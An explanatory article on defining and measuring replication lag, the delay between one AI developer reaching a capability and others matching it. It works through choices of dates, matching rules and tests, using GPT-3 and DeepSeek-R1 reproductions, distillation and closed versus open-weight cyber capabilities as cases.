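# How to define and measure the replication lag of an AI model

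## What is replication lag, and why do people measure it?

Replication lag is the time between one developer reaching an AI capability and other developers reaching it. Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight models. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only through its developer's service, or not at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The most capable models have mostly been closed, with open-weight models some months behind. Estimates of that delay published in 2026 range from about three to about ten months, and much of the disagreement is over what to count.

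Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the capability immediately but does not learn how to train such a model.

To compare models, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, so several organisations combine the results of many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares its index to an exam in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the questions. A statistical fit to all the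 right and wrong answers estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is another capability index. On any benchmark or index, the frontier is the best score that any eligible model has reached up to a given date, so it rises in steps and never falls.

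Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. More compute generally improves performance, and the cost of reaching a given performance falls as chips and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a given accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models also need less compute over time to reach a given performance. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) has an ECI of 133 and the first GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126, but DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Developers who could not afford a capability when it first appeared can often afford it later, which is one reason they catch up.

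### Four choices behind the formula

Written out, the definition is a subtraction:

lag = date of the matching model − date of the reference model

The reference model is the earlier model whose capability others are trying to reach, and the matching model is the first later model that meets a stated matching rule. Until a model meets the rule, the lag has only a lower bound, which grows by one day each day. Using the formula requires choosing two dates, a matching rule, a set of tests and a set of eligible models.

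Each of these choices can change the measured lag by months. A developer may announce a model, open it to paying users and publish its weights on three different days. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of its largest version's weights, so a lag that ends at the announcement is almost nine months shorter than one that ends at the release of the weights. If the reference model scores 50, a later model that scores 49 fails a strict matching rule but may pass one that allows for noise in test scores. A rule can also restrict matches to models whose developers followed the original method.

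The measured lag depends just as much on the choice of tests. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which includes tests withheld from the public, it was about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

The measured lag depends on which models are eligible. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on December 3, 2026 that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days before. Among American open-weight models, the leader was Amazon Ergo, whose score a closed model had reached 177 days before. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Including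 those unreleased models could lengthen the lag but not shorten it.

### Three quantities called lag

Even with all these choices settled, people use the word for three different quantities.

The time to full reproduction starts with a particular model and ends when someone else uses the same method and scale to train a new model that matches the original's measured performance. It measures how hard the original is to copy.

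The time to a capability match starts with the same model but ends when any eligible developer reaches its performance by any method. A full reproduction counts as a capability match, so if the tests and the eligible developers are the same, the match cannot come later than the reproduction. It often comes much sooner. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that another developer produced a better model than OpenAI's GPT-3 after seven months, and that a deliberate replication succeeded after 23 months.

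The time gap on a given day is how long ago the best closed model was at the level of that day's best open-weight model. It has no fixed reference model, so its value can change from day to day. Epoch AI computed it for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 and reported an average of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same idea to hacking skills, with GLM-5.3 as the open-weight leader in October 2026.

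An invented example with four models shows how far the three can diverge.

| Model | Kind | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | January 2025 | 50 |
| B | Closed | July 2025 | 60 |
| P | Open-weight, trained by a new method | October 2025 | 55 |
| Q | Open-weight, trained by A's published method at A's scale | January 2026 | 50 |

Q is the full reproduction of A, and it took twelve months. P had already passed A's score in October 2025, so the time to a capability match is nine months. The time gap on the day of P's release is three months, because the first closed model to score at least 55 was B, in July 2025. All three figures are correct, and a headline writer could call any of them "the lag".

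By January 2026 the time gap in the example has doubled to six months, although no score has changed, because P is still the best open-weight model and the gap is counted from July. A real example from Raschka's data is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind 29 days later, in early December. Between open-weight releases, the time gap grows by one day each day, then drops when a better open-weight model appears. By contrast, the date of a capability match stays fixed once the match has happened.

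The time gap also differs from the score gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on one date. In the example, the score gap is five points in both October and January. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same moment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index by the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the closed leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51. Alongside its four-month time gap, Epoch AI reports a score gap of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

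Every capability can reach all developers after a finite delay while the leaders stay ahead, unless performance hits a ceiling or the leaders stop advancing. This is possible because cheaper training has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues distinguish. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance each year, including for the richest developers.

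### What the estimates are for

One use of replication lag is to judge what a developer gains by withholding something, such as a model's weights. Commey argues that keeping weights private delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable capability. A well-funded group may be able to steal weights, train on a hosted model's outputs, buy access through intermediaries or download a foreign model. Commey models each group's wait for an adequate substitute as exponentially distributed with rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If immediate release would give a group a capability worth q, then t years later the release adds, on average, q·e^(−λt) to what the group would have had anyway, because e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still be waiting for a substitute.

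With Commey's baseline values, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait 1.43. After one year, release has added about 39 percent of q for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders, so withholding the model has hurt the defenders more. These rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that release is better, because release is irreversible and also arms casual attackers who would otherwise have found no substitute. But the calculation shows that the decision depends on how long each group of concern would take to get a matching capability, which has to be estimated separately for each group. A public release date is a poor estimate of this lag, because a small organisation may be unable to use a model that it can freely download. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run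 AI models, for its open-weight Kimi K3.

The time to full reproduction also matters when deciding when to publish a paper. Developers have delayed papers partly for this reason; Rethink Priorities puts the delays at four months for GPT-3 and nine for DeepMind's Gopher. Keeping a method secret delays reproduction by the difference between the time others need without the paper and the time they need with it. If the aim is to keep the capability itself scarce, the benefit ends once someone matches the capability by another method, even if the original method is still secret.

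Defenders have a more pressing reason to measure the lag. Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier to casual misuse, but existing copies keep working and their owners can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the delay between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this delay at four to seven months for hacking skills.

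Defenders want to know how long open-weight models will take to match the capabilities of today's closed frontier. Nobody can observe that yet, so people use the time gap as an estimate, assuming that open-weight developers will need about as long for the next advance as they needed for the last. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the larger jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

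Companies and governments also use lag estimates to judge who is ahead. The time gap suits comparisons between countries, which look at American and Chinese models instead of closed and open-weight ones. In July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The score gap matters more for commercial competition, because customers choose among the models available at the time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample. In the paper's economic model, that narrowing roughly doubles the competitive pressure on every seller of closed models and makes their products lose value faster.

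How far a follower trails a leader in time and how long it would need to draw level are different quantities, though they are easy to confuse. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls them calendar lag and catch-up time in a model of two rival countries. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. About 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Gan takes both figures from an outside scenario and fits the model to them, so they illustrate the distinction but don't measure any real country. The model still shows how catch-up time can differ for the same lag, since a follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

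## What counts as having reproduced a model?

A matching rule has to state what the later developer must achieve, and developers say they have "reproduced" a model after achievements of very different difficulty. Five claims are common. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The new model equals the reference model's scores on some tests.
2. The new model equals the reference model's overall capability.
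3. The developer rebuilt the reference model's training method at a smaller scale.
4. The developer rebuilt the method at the original scale and reached the original performance, which makes it a full reproduction.
5. The developer achieved a full reproduction and published its data, code and weights, so that others can repeat the work.

Developers can match a model on some tests within weeks of its release. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) documents a project to rebuild the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the open. It reports that in March 2025 a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on solutions to programming contests, could outperform Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about two weeks earlier, on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The lag on that test was therefore about two weeks, but olympiad problems give little idea of whether the small model could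 do the rest of what Claude does.

The list ranks the claims by how much they show about the developer's own know-how. A model can meet a stronger claim but fail a weaker one, because a small-scale rebuild usually falls short of the original's capability. So the lag doesn't necessarily increase with each claim on the list.

Computer scientists have established terms for part of this. Their main professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group has "reproduced" a result if it used the authors' artifacts, and "replicated" it if it developed its artifacts completely independently. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines artifacts as digital objects such as software, scripts and input datasets. Before 2020 ACM used the two words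 the other way round, so older computing papers may do the same.

By these definitions, a group reproduces a result when it downloads a model's weights and reruns its tests, and replicates one when it writes its own code, gathers its own data and trains a new model to the same performance. Few developers publish enough for anyone to rerun the original training, so a full reproduction of an AI model would usually count as "replicated" in ACM's terms.

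ACM also requires the second group to obtain the measurement "with stated precision", which claims about AI models often leave out. Even identical weights can produce different scores. When Hugging Face retested six small models that DeepSeek had published, the largest scored 63.0 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, against DeepSeek's reported 70.0. Another scored 69.7 against 72.6. Hugging Face thinks the differences probably come from how many answers each team sampled per problem. A rebuilt model that scores a few points below the published figure may therefore be as good as the original.

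### Four answers for GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and kept the weights private. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced what happened next through nine cases, including GPT-3. He calls seven of them GPT-3-like, meaning that they predict text, use all their parameters on every input, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's training compute.

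Cottier's definition of replication is strict. The developer must start from random weights, use an identical architecture and end within 2 percent of the original's performance on the same benchmarks. Cottier calls the 2 percent "somewhat arbitrary". A developer who changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model has done "incremental research", which Cottier counts as a separate way for a capability to spread. Different rules pick out different models:

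| Matching rule | Model | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than GPT-3, by any method | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 |
| GPT-3's method at a smaller scale | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 |
| GPT-3's architecture and scale, scores within 2 percent | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 |
| Clearly better than GPT-3, with weights that anyone can download | None by November 2022 | More than 29 |

Gopher's seven-month lag ends when DeepMind developed the model, a year before it published the paper. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but according to Cottier it had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably they improved with scale. Seven months is therefore roughly how long a rich laboratory needed once it knew what to build, and would be a poor guide to how a laboratory with fewer resources would fare.

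EleutherAI, an independent research collective, did set out to replicate GPT-3. Its best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters, used at most about a third of GPT-3's training compute and performed significantly worse. Cottier counts the attempt as a failure. However, GPT-NeoX-20B was the most open of the nine models in the study, because only its developer released the full training dataset. No model in the study combined GPT-3's scale with that openness, so none supports the fifth and strongest claim.

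OPT-175B only just qualifies as a replication. On the 14 benchmarks that both developers reported, its accuracy was on average about 2 percent below GPT-3's. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable overall. If so, the 23-month figure depends on which benchmarks Meta ran, and a broader test would give only a lower bound on the time it took to fully reproduce GPT-3. OPT-175B was also not fully open-weight, because researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights.

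The 23 months are also a poor measure of how hard the work was. Cottier estimates that Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, with a core team of 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25. The final training run cost Meta about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, largely because newer chips did more computation per dollar. Meta had therefore not begun for most of the 23 months, and a replication lag includes the time before somebody with enough money and skill decides to try.

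As methods improve, fewer developers have a reason to fully reproduce an older model. In March 2022 DeepMind published new rules for dividing compute between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Cottier calculates that under these rules a model with 15 billion parameters could equal GPT-3 with a third of the training compute. By the time Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, a developer starting afresh who wanted only GPT-3's capability would have wasted money by copying its architecture. A lag measured to the first full reproduction may therefore keep growing because nobody wants to make one.

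### How much does publication speed up a reproduction?

The strongest claim on the list requires published code. Cottier estimated how much time such code would have saved the two teams that tried to copy GPT-3. The best guess is two months for GPT-NeoX-20B, with a 90 percent interval of one to six months, and two weeks for Meta's OPT-175B, with an interval of one to six weeks. Cottier attributes the difference to Meta's greater talent and resources.

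These are one researcher's judgements, based on project records and conversations with developers. They look more alike as a share of each project's length. EleutherAI's contributors, most of them part-time, worked on their code for about 14 months, and Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks. Published code would therefore have saved each team roughly 14 to 18 percent of its time. But saving two weeks would hardly have changed a measured lag of 23 months.

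Other kinds of publication had effects of similar size. Cottier estimates that the shortage of large datasets, and of code for preparing them, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks, with an interval of one to ten weeks. Publishing a model's hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, saves a replicator about 8 percent of the total compute cost, with an interval of 1 to 20 percent. The largest estimate is for the knowledge that GPT-3 existed, which OpenAI could hardly have withheld once it announced the model. Cottier's best guess is that this knowledge brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months.

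### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 but withheld much of the training recipe. Others already had access to the model's capabilities, so the many attempts to rebuild it that year are an unusually clear test of whether they knew how to train such a model.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek trained it from a conventional model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and the training made successful attempts more likely. R1-Zero had only this training, while R1 also learned from curated examples in separate stages. DeepSeek then trained a family of smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to repeat this work and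 lists what DeepSeek did not release, including the training data and the detailed settings of the main stages.

DeepSeek had also given outsiders a result they could afford to reproduce. It applied R1-Zero's training method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and published the scores. In March 2025, two months after R1 came out, two teams reported that they had matched those scores.

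A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University described its attempt in *DAPO* (2025). It started with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek had named. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward Rᵢ, which in this project was 1 if correct and −1 if not. The algorithm then computes how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

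Training makes answers more likely when Aᵢ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Using only this published method, the team scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47 percent. This gap suggests that the R1 paper may have left out critical details.

Four additions closed the gap. The team let unlikely words gain probability faster, gave long answers more weight in the calculation, and softened the penalty for answers that ran past the length limit. These three changes raised the score from 30 to 42. The fourth addressed a flaw in the formula. When every answer in a group is correct, each reward equals the mean, so every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens more often as the model improves. The team therefore kept sampling until each batch contained only problems with both correct and incorrect answers, and the score rose to 50.

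Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, kept DeepSeek's main idea of applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model and checking answers with simple rules. They replaced DeepSeek's algorithm with PPO, an older one, and rewarded only correct answers, whereas DeepSeek had also rewarded correct formatting. Whether they followed DeepSeek's method depends on how narrowly one defines it. Their model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024 against DeepSeek's 47.0, a difference of a third of one problem, and was about half a point ahead on two other tests. They released their code, data and weights.

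Claims about scale need the same care. Hu and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But each of its steps used 8,192 answers (128 problems with 64 answers each), while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 512 per step (32 problems with 16 answers each). A tenth as many steps, each 16 times as large, comes to about 1.6 times as many answers, so the recipe did not obviously take less compute. *DAPO* reports needing half of DeepSeek's steps. Its steps also contain 512 answers, so the comparison is fairer, although the team generated additional answers that it discarded.

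Both teams rebuilt one stage of training on top of a model that another company had made. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5 models, which already showed strong self-reflection before any reinforcement learning, so a success with them might not carry over to other base models. They trained ten base models and saw reflective behaviour emerge in small models outside the Qwen family, though training unfolded differently across base models.

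No project in Zhang and colleagues' survey rebuilt R1 or R1-Zero at its original scale. Both were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, while none of the 15 outside reinforcement learning projects in the survey started from a model with more than 32 billion. At least three of the 15 started from small models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions, so those models already had some of R1's skill. After 100 days, outside teams had only partially reproduced R1. Even the successful 32-billion-parameter projects would not count under Cottier's definition, because no team started from random weights.

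Hugging Face's plan to reproduce R1 had three steps, and the first proved easiest. The steps were to reproduce DeepSeek's small models by training on R1's solutions, to repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and to turn a base model into a finished reasoning model through several stages. Hugging Face marked the first step complete on May 26, 2025, four months after R1's release. A year later, it had not marked either of the others complete.

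The model that completed the first step, OpenR1-Distill-7B, has a good case for the strongest claim on the list, provided that the reference model is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and not R1. Both developers started from the same Qwen base model and trained it on R1's solutions, and Hugging Face published its data and recipe. The scores also show how much the wording of a matching rule can decide:

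| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's 7B model, tested by Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The averages are 58.5 and 58.7, well within Cottier's 2 percent. The model would fail a rule that required a match on every test, because of its MATH-500 score. It narrowly wins on AIME 2024, but would lose if the rule used DeepSeek's own figure of 55.5 for that test.

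### Is a distilled model a reproduction?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, training adjusts the student to minimise −log π(c | q), where π(c | q) is the probability that the student generates the teacher's worked answer c when given the question q. The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but does not need to know how the teacher was trained.

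Distillation worked much better on R1 than rebuilding the method did. Every model below started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 50 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 |
| AM | Distillation from R1 | 72.7 |

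AM, an outside project, used 1.4 million examples, but far fewer can help. Zhang and colleagues list a model, s1K-1.1, that scored 56.7 after training on 1,000 of R1's solutions. That is higher than either team scored by rebuilding DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, though s1K-1.1 had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

The case for counting distilled models is that they spread the capability. Someone who uses a model to find software flaws or to undercut a competitor gets the same benefit whether or not the model was distilled. Leaving distilled models out of the lag measurement would overestimate how long a capability stays scarce, and therefore how long defenders have to prepare.

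The argument against counting a student model as a replication is that it depends on its teacher. The student's developer may be unable to reach the same level alone, and cannot begin until the teacher's outputs are available. If the teacher's developer cuts off access, the student's developer may need much longer to build its next model. Counting the student as a replication would credit its developer with know-how that the result does not demonstrate.

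Whether to count distilled models depends on how the lag estimate will be used. An estimate of when attackers will have a capability should include them, while an estimate of how far a country could get without foreign models should exclude them or at least report them separately. In either case, a distilled model counts as a capability match at most, unless the reference model was itself distilled, as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was.

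Excluding models distilled from a competitor's model is difficult in practice, because a developer can say it used distillation without saying whose model was the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers who distil from their own models, which borrows no capability from a competitor. They compress a large model into a small one, merge several specialised models into one, or use an earlier version of a model to restore skills that later training erased.

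It is harder to establish how many months distillation takes off the lag than how many points it adds to a score, and the evidence from 2026 is indirect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with so much less compute would have trouble staying within months of the leaders by repeating the leaders' work, so they are probably saving effort somewhere. Distillation could explain this, but so could talented staff, published research and falling costs.

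Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own, and concludes that distillation does not explain their whole lead over American open-weight developers. It argues that distillation mainly shortens the last and most expensive stretch, from a strong base model to one near the frontier. Sequoia invests in the industry and has an interest in the answer. The R1 results fit its account, since the student models started from a capable base model and gained over 20 points from the teacher's solutions. But those results come from mathematics problems and a teacher whose weights were public, whereas a developer copying a closed model has to collect outputs through a service whose owner may be trying to stop it.

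Estimating how many months distillation takes off the lag would require comparing the lag with access to a teacher model to the lag without it, and only one of the two happens for any given model. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) notes that every four to six months, a new open-weight model sets off another round of talk that the gap with closed models has nearly closed. Distillation could produce this pattern, because each new closed model is a new teacher, but so could ordinary development cycles. We can't tell these explanations apart from release dates alone.

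## Which dates should the lag run between?

Developers rarely release a model to the public on the day they finish it. Up to seven events can mark a model's arrival, and a lag can start or end at any of them.

| Event | What changes that day | What a lag between two such dates measures |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The developer has the finished model | How far apart two developers are in building models |
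| Internal use | The developer's own staff start working with it | How long one developer's staff had such a model before another's |
| Announcement | Outsiders learn that the capability exists | How long until a second developer claims the same capability |
| Paper | Outsiders learn how the developer made it | How long until a second developer documents a comparable result |
| Restricted access | Selected partners can use it | How much sooner one developer's partners had the capability |
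| General access | Anyone can sign up to use it | How long customers wait for a second supplier |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can run and modify it | How long one open-weight model takes to match another |

Few models go through all seven, and the order varies. A closed model has no date for the last row, so a lag from a closed model to downloadable weights always runs between two different kinds of date. Such a lag is fine for describing a real wait, such as the time until anyone can run a capability on their own machines, but it is misleading if people read it as how far one developer is behind the other, because it includes time that one of them spent testing, writing or holding back.

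Even the end of training can be hard to date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model learns from its main body of text. Most of what went into K3.1 Pro therefore existed by July 2026, three months before its launch.

Versions of a model can also differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Some published test results came from the early checkpoint. Pairing those results with the April date would underestimate what the partners had, so the score and the date need to come from the same version.

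### Gopher's seven months

Cottier's lags of 7 months for Gopher and 23 months for OPT-175B both start at the publication of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but end at different kinds of events.

In a footnote to the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier takes Gopher's date from its model card, a summary sheet that developers publish alongside a model. DeepMind entered December 2020 under "Model Date". That was when training ended, since *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher was trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020. But on the card for OPT-175B in *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) entered Meta's release date, May 3, 2022, in the same field.

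DeepMind published its paper in December 2021, so Gopher's lag from paper to paper is 19 months. Meta finished training OPT-175B about four months before publishing, so its lag from the GPT-3 paper to the end of training is also about 19 months. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before its own paper, which allows two further versions of each lag:

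| Start (GPT-3) | End (later model) | Gopher, months | OPT-175B, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | End of training | 7 | 19 |
| Paper | Paper | 19 | 23 |
| End of training | End of training | 14 | 26 |
| End of training | Paper | 26 | 30 |

Cottier's two figures come from different rows, the 7 months from the first and the 23 months from the second. Comparing them makes Meta look 16 months slower than DeepMind. On matching dates, Meta finished its model 12 months after DeepMind and published it only 4 months after.

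A short formula shows where the bias comes from. If each developer's delay is the time from the end of training to publication, then:

lag between papers = lag between ends of training + later developer's delay − earlier developer's delay

For Gopher this is 14 + 12 − 7 = 19 months, and for OPT-175B it is 26 + 4 − 7 = 23 months. If the two developers' delays are equal, they cancel out. Measuring from the earlier model's publication to the end of the follower's training subtracts the earlier developer's delay without adding the follower's, so the follower looks faster than it was. Measuring from the end of the earlier model's training to the follower's publication makes the follower look slower than it was.

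Cottier's seven months is still a reasonable answer to the narrower question of how soon after the GPT-3 paper DeepMind had a better model. It would also measure how fast DeepMind responded if DeepMind had started work in May 2020, which is doubtful. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 became public, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier also suspects that news of unpublished models sometimes travels between labs.

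The GPT-3 paper also drew little public attention at first. According to Cottier, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their eventual peak until July 11, 2020, more than six weeks after publication. They rose sharply when early users of OpenAI's service began posting demonstrations. If a developer noticed GPT-3 only then, a lag counted from the paper includes six weeks before the developer knew about the model.

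The 23-month lag for OPT-175B ends with a restricted release, because researchers had to apply for the weights. Still, Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could have obtained them.

### How early could the papers have appeared?

Some delay is unavoidable because developers have to test a model and write up the results. Cottier allows about three months for this work and subtracts that from the full delays of seven months for GPT-3 and twelve for Gopher, which gives estimated avoidable delays of four and nine months.

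The evidence of deliberate delay is stronger for OpenAI than for DeepMind. A senior OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by months. For Gopher, Cottier infers the motive from DeepMind's reasons for withholding the weights and code.

If both teams had published as early as they could, the papers would have come out in about January 2020 and March 2021, 14 months apart instead of 19. DeepMind held its paper back five months longer than OpenAI did, which added five months to the lag. Cottier based the three-month allowance on intuition, and Meta took four months over OPT-175B. But the length of the allowance hardly affects the lag. With a four-month allowance, the avoidable delays fall to three and eight months, and the papers would still have been 14 months apart.

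### The hidden lead of closed developers

Until a developer releases a finished model, outsiders compare other developers' models with an older one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap between the end of GPT-4's training and its release in March 2023 at 218 days. OpenAI would therefore have had the model by early August 2022, and outsiders could not have included it in a public ranking for the next seven months.

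An unreleased model affects the lag only if it was the first to reach the level in question. Counting from August 2022 adds 218 days to the lag of any open-weight model that later matched GPT-4, but nothing to the lag of one that matched only GPT-3, because OpenAI had reached that level long before. For that weaker model, GPT-4 increases only the score gap.

Anthropic released its strongest models of 2026 in stages. On April 7 it gave Mythos Preview to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. On June 9 it released Claude Mythos 5, along with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Glasswing participants therefore had a model of this class 63 days before the general public. Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would be 114 days before Fable 5's release.

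AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how much these stages matter. AISI tested both models on three simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a cyberattack on its own, and found them about equal. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. The same match then gives six different lags:

| Start | Days to K3.1 Pro's launch | Days to its weights |
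|---|---|---|
| Mid-February: assumed end of Mythos training | 250 | 262 |
| April 7: partners get Mythos Preview | 199 | 211 |
| June 9: Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | 136 | 148 |

The upper two rows use Mythos Preview as the reference model. AISI compared against Mythos 5, but Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, so a model that equals Mythos 5 has probably reached Mythos Preview's level too. The February row is the weakest because Anthropic's early checkpoint was far behind the April version, so the company may not yet have had a model that strong in mid-February. Even without that row, the lag ranges from four and a half to seven months without any disagreement about test scores.

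Hidden leads can also distort a trend. Cloutier and colleagues report that open models have been catching up faster with each generation, and they consider the objection that closed developers now spend longer on safety testing. By the formula above, a longer delay before a closed release would shorten the lag between releases even if open developers had not become any faster. They reply that long delays are not new, since GPT-4's was nearly twice the one they assume for Mythos. If those two models are typical, delays have become shorter, which on its own would make the measured lag grow. That would strengthen their finding, but two models are very few for a trend, and the date for one of them is assumed.

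### Open-weight models that start as a service

Open-weight models, like closed ones, can have a gap between dates, because a developer may offer a model through its own service before anyone can download it.

Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's service on October 23, when the company was promising to release the weights by November 4 (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot published them on November 4, and TechNode reported the release the next morning (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). For the 12 days between those dates, K3.1 Pro was a closed model that its developer had promised to open.

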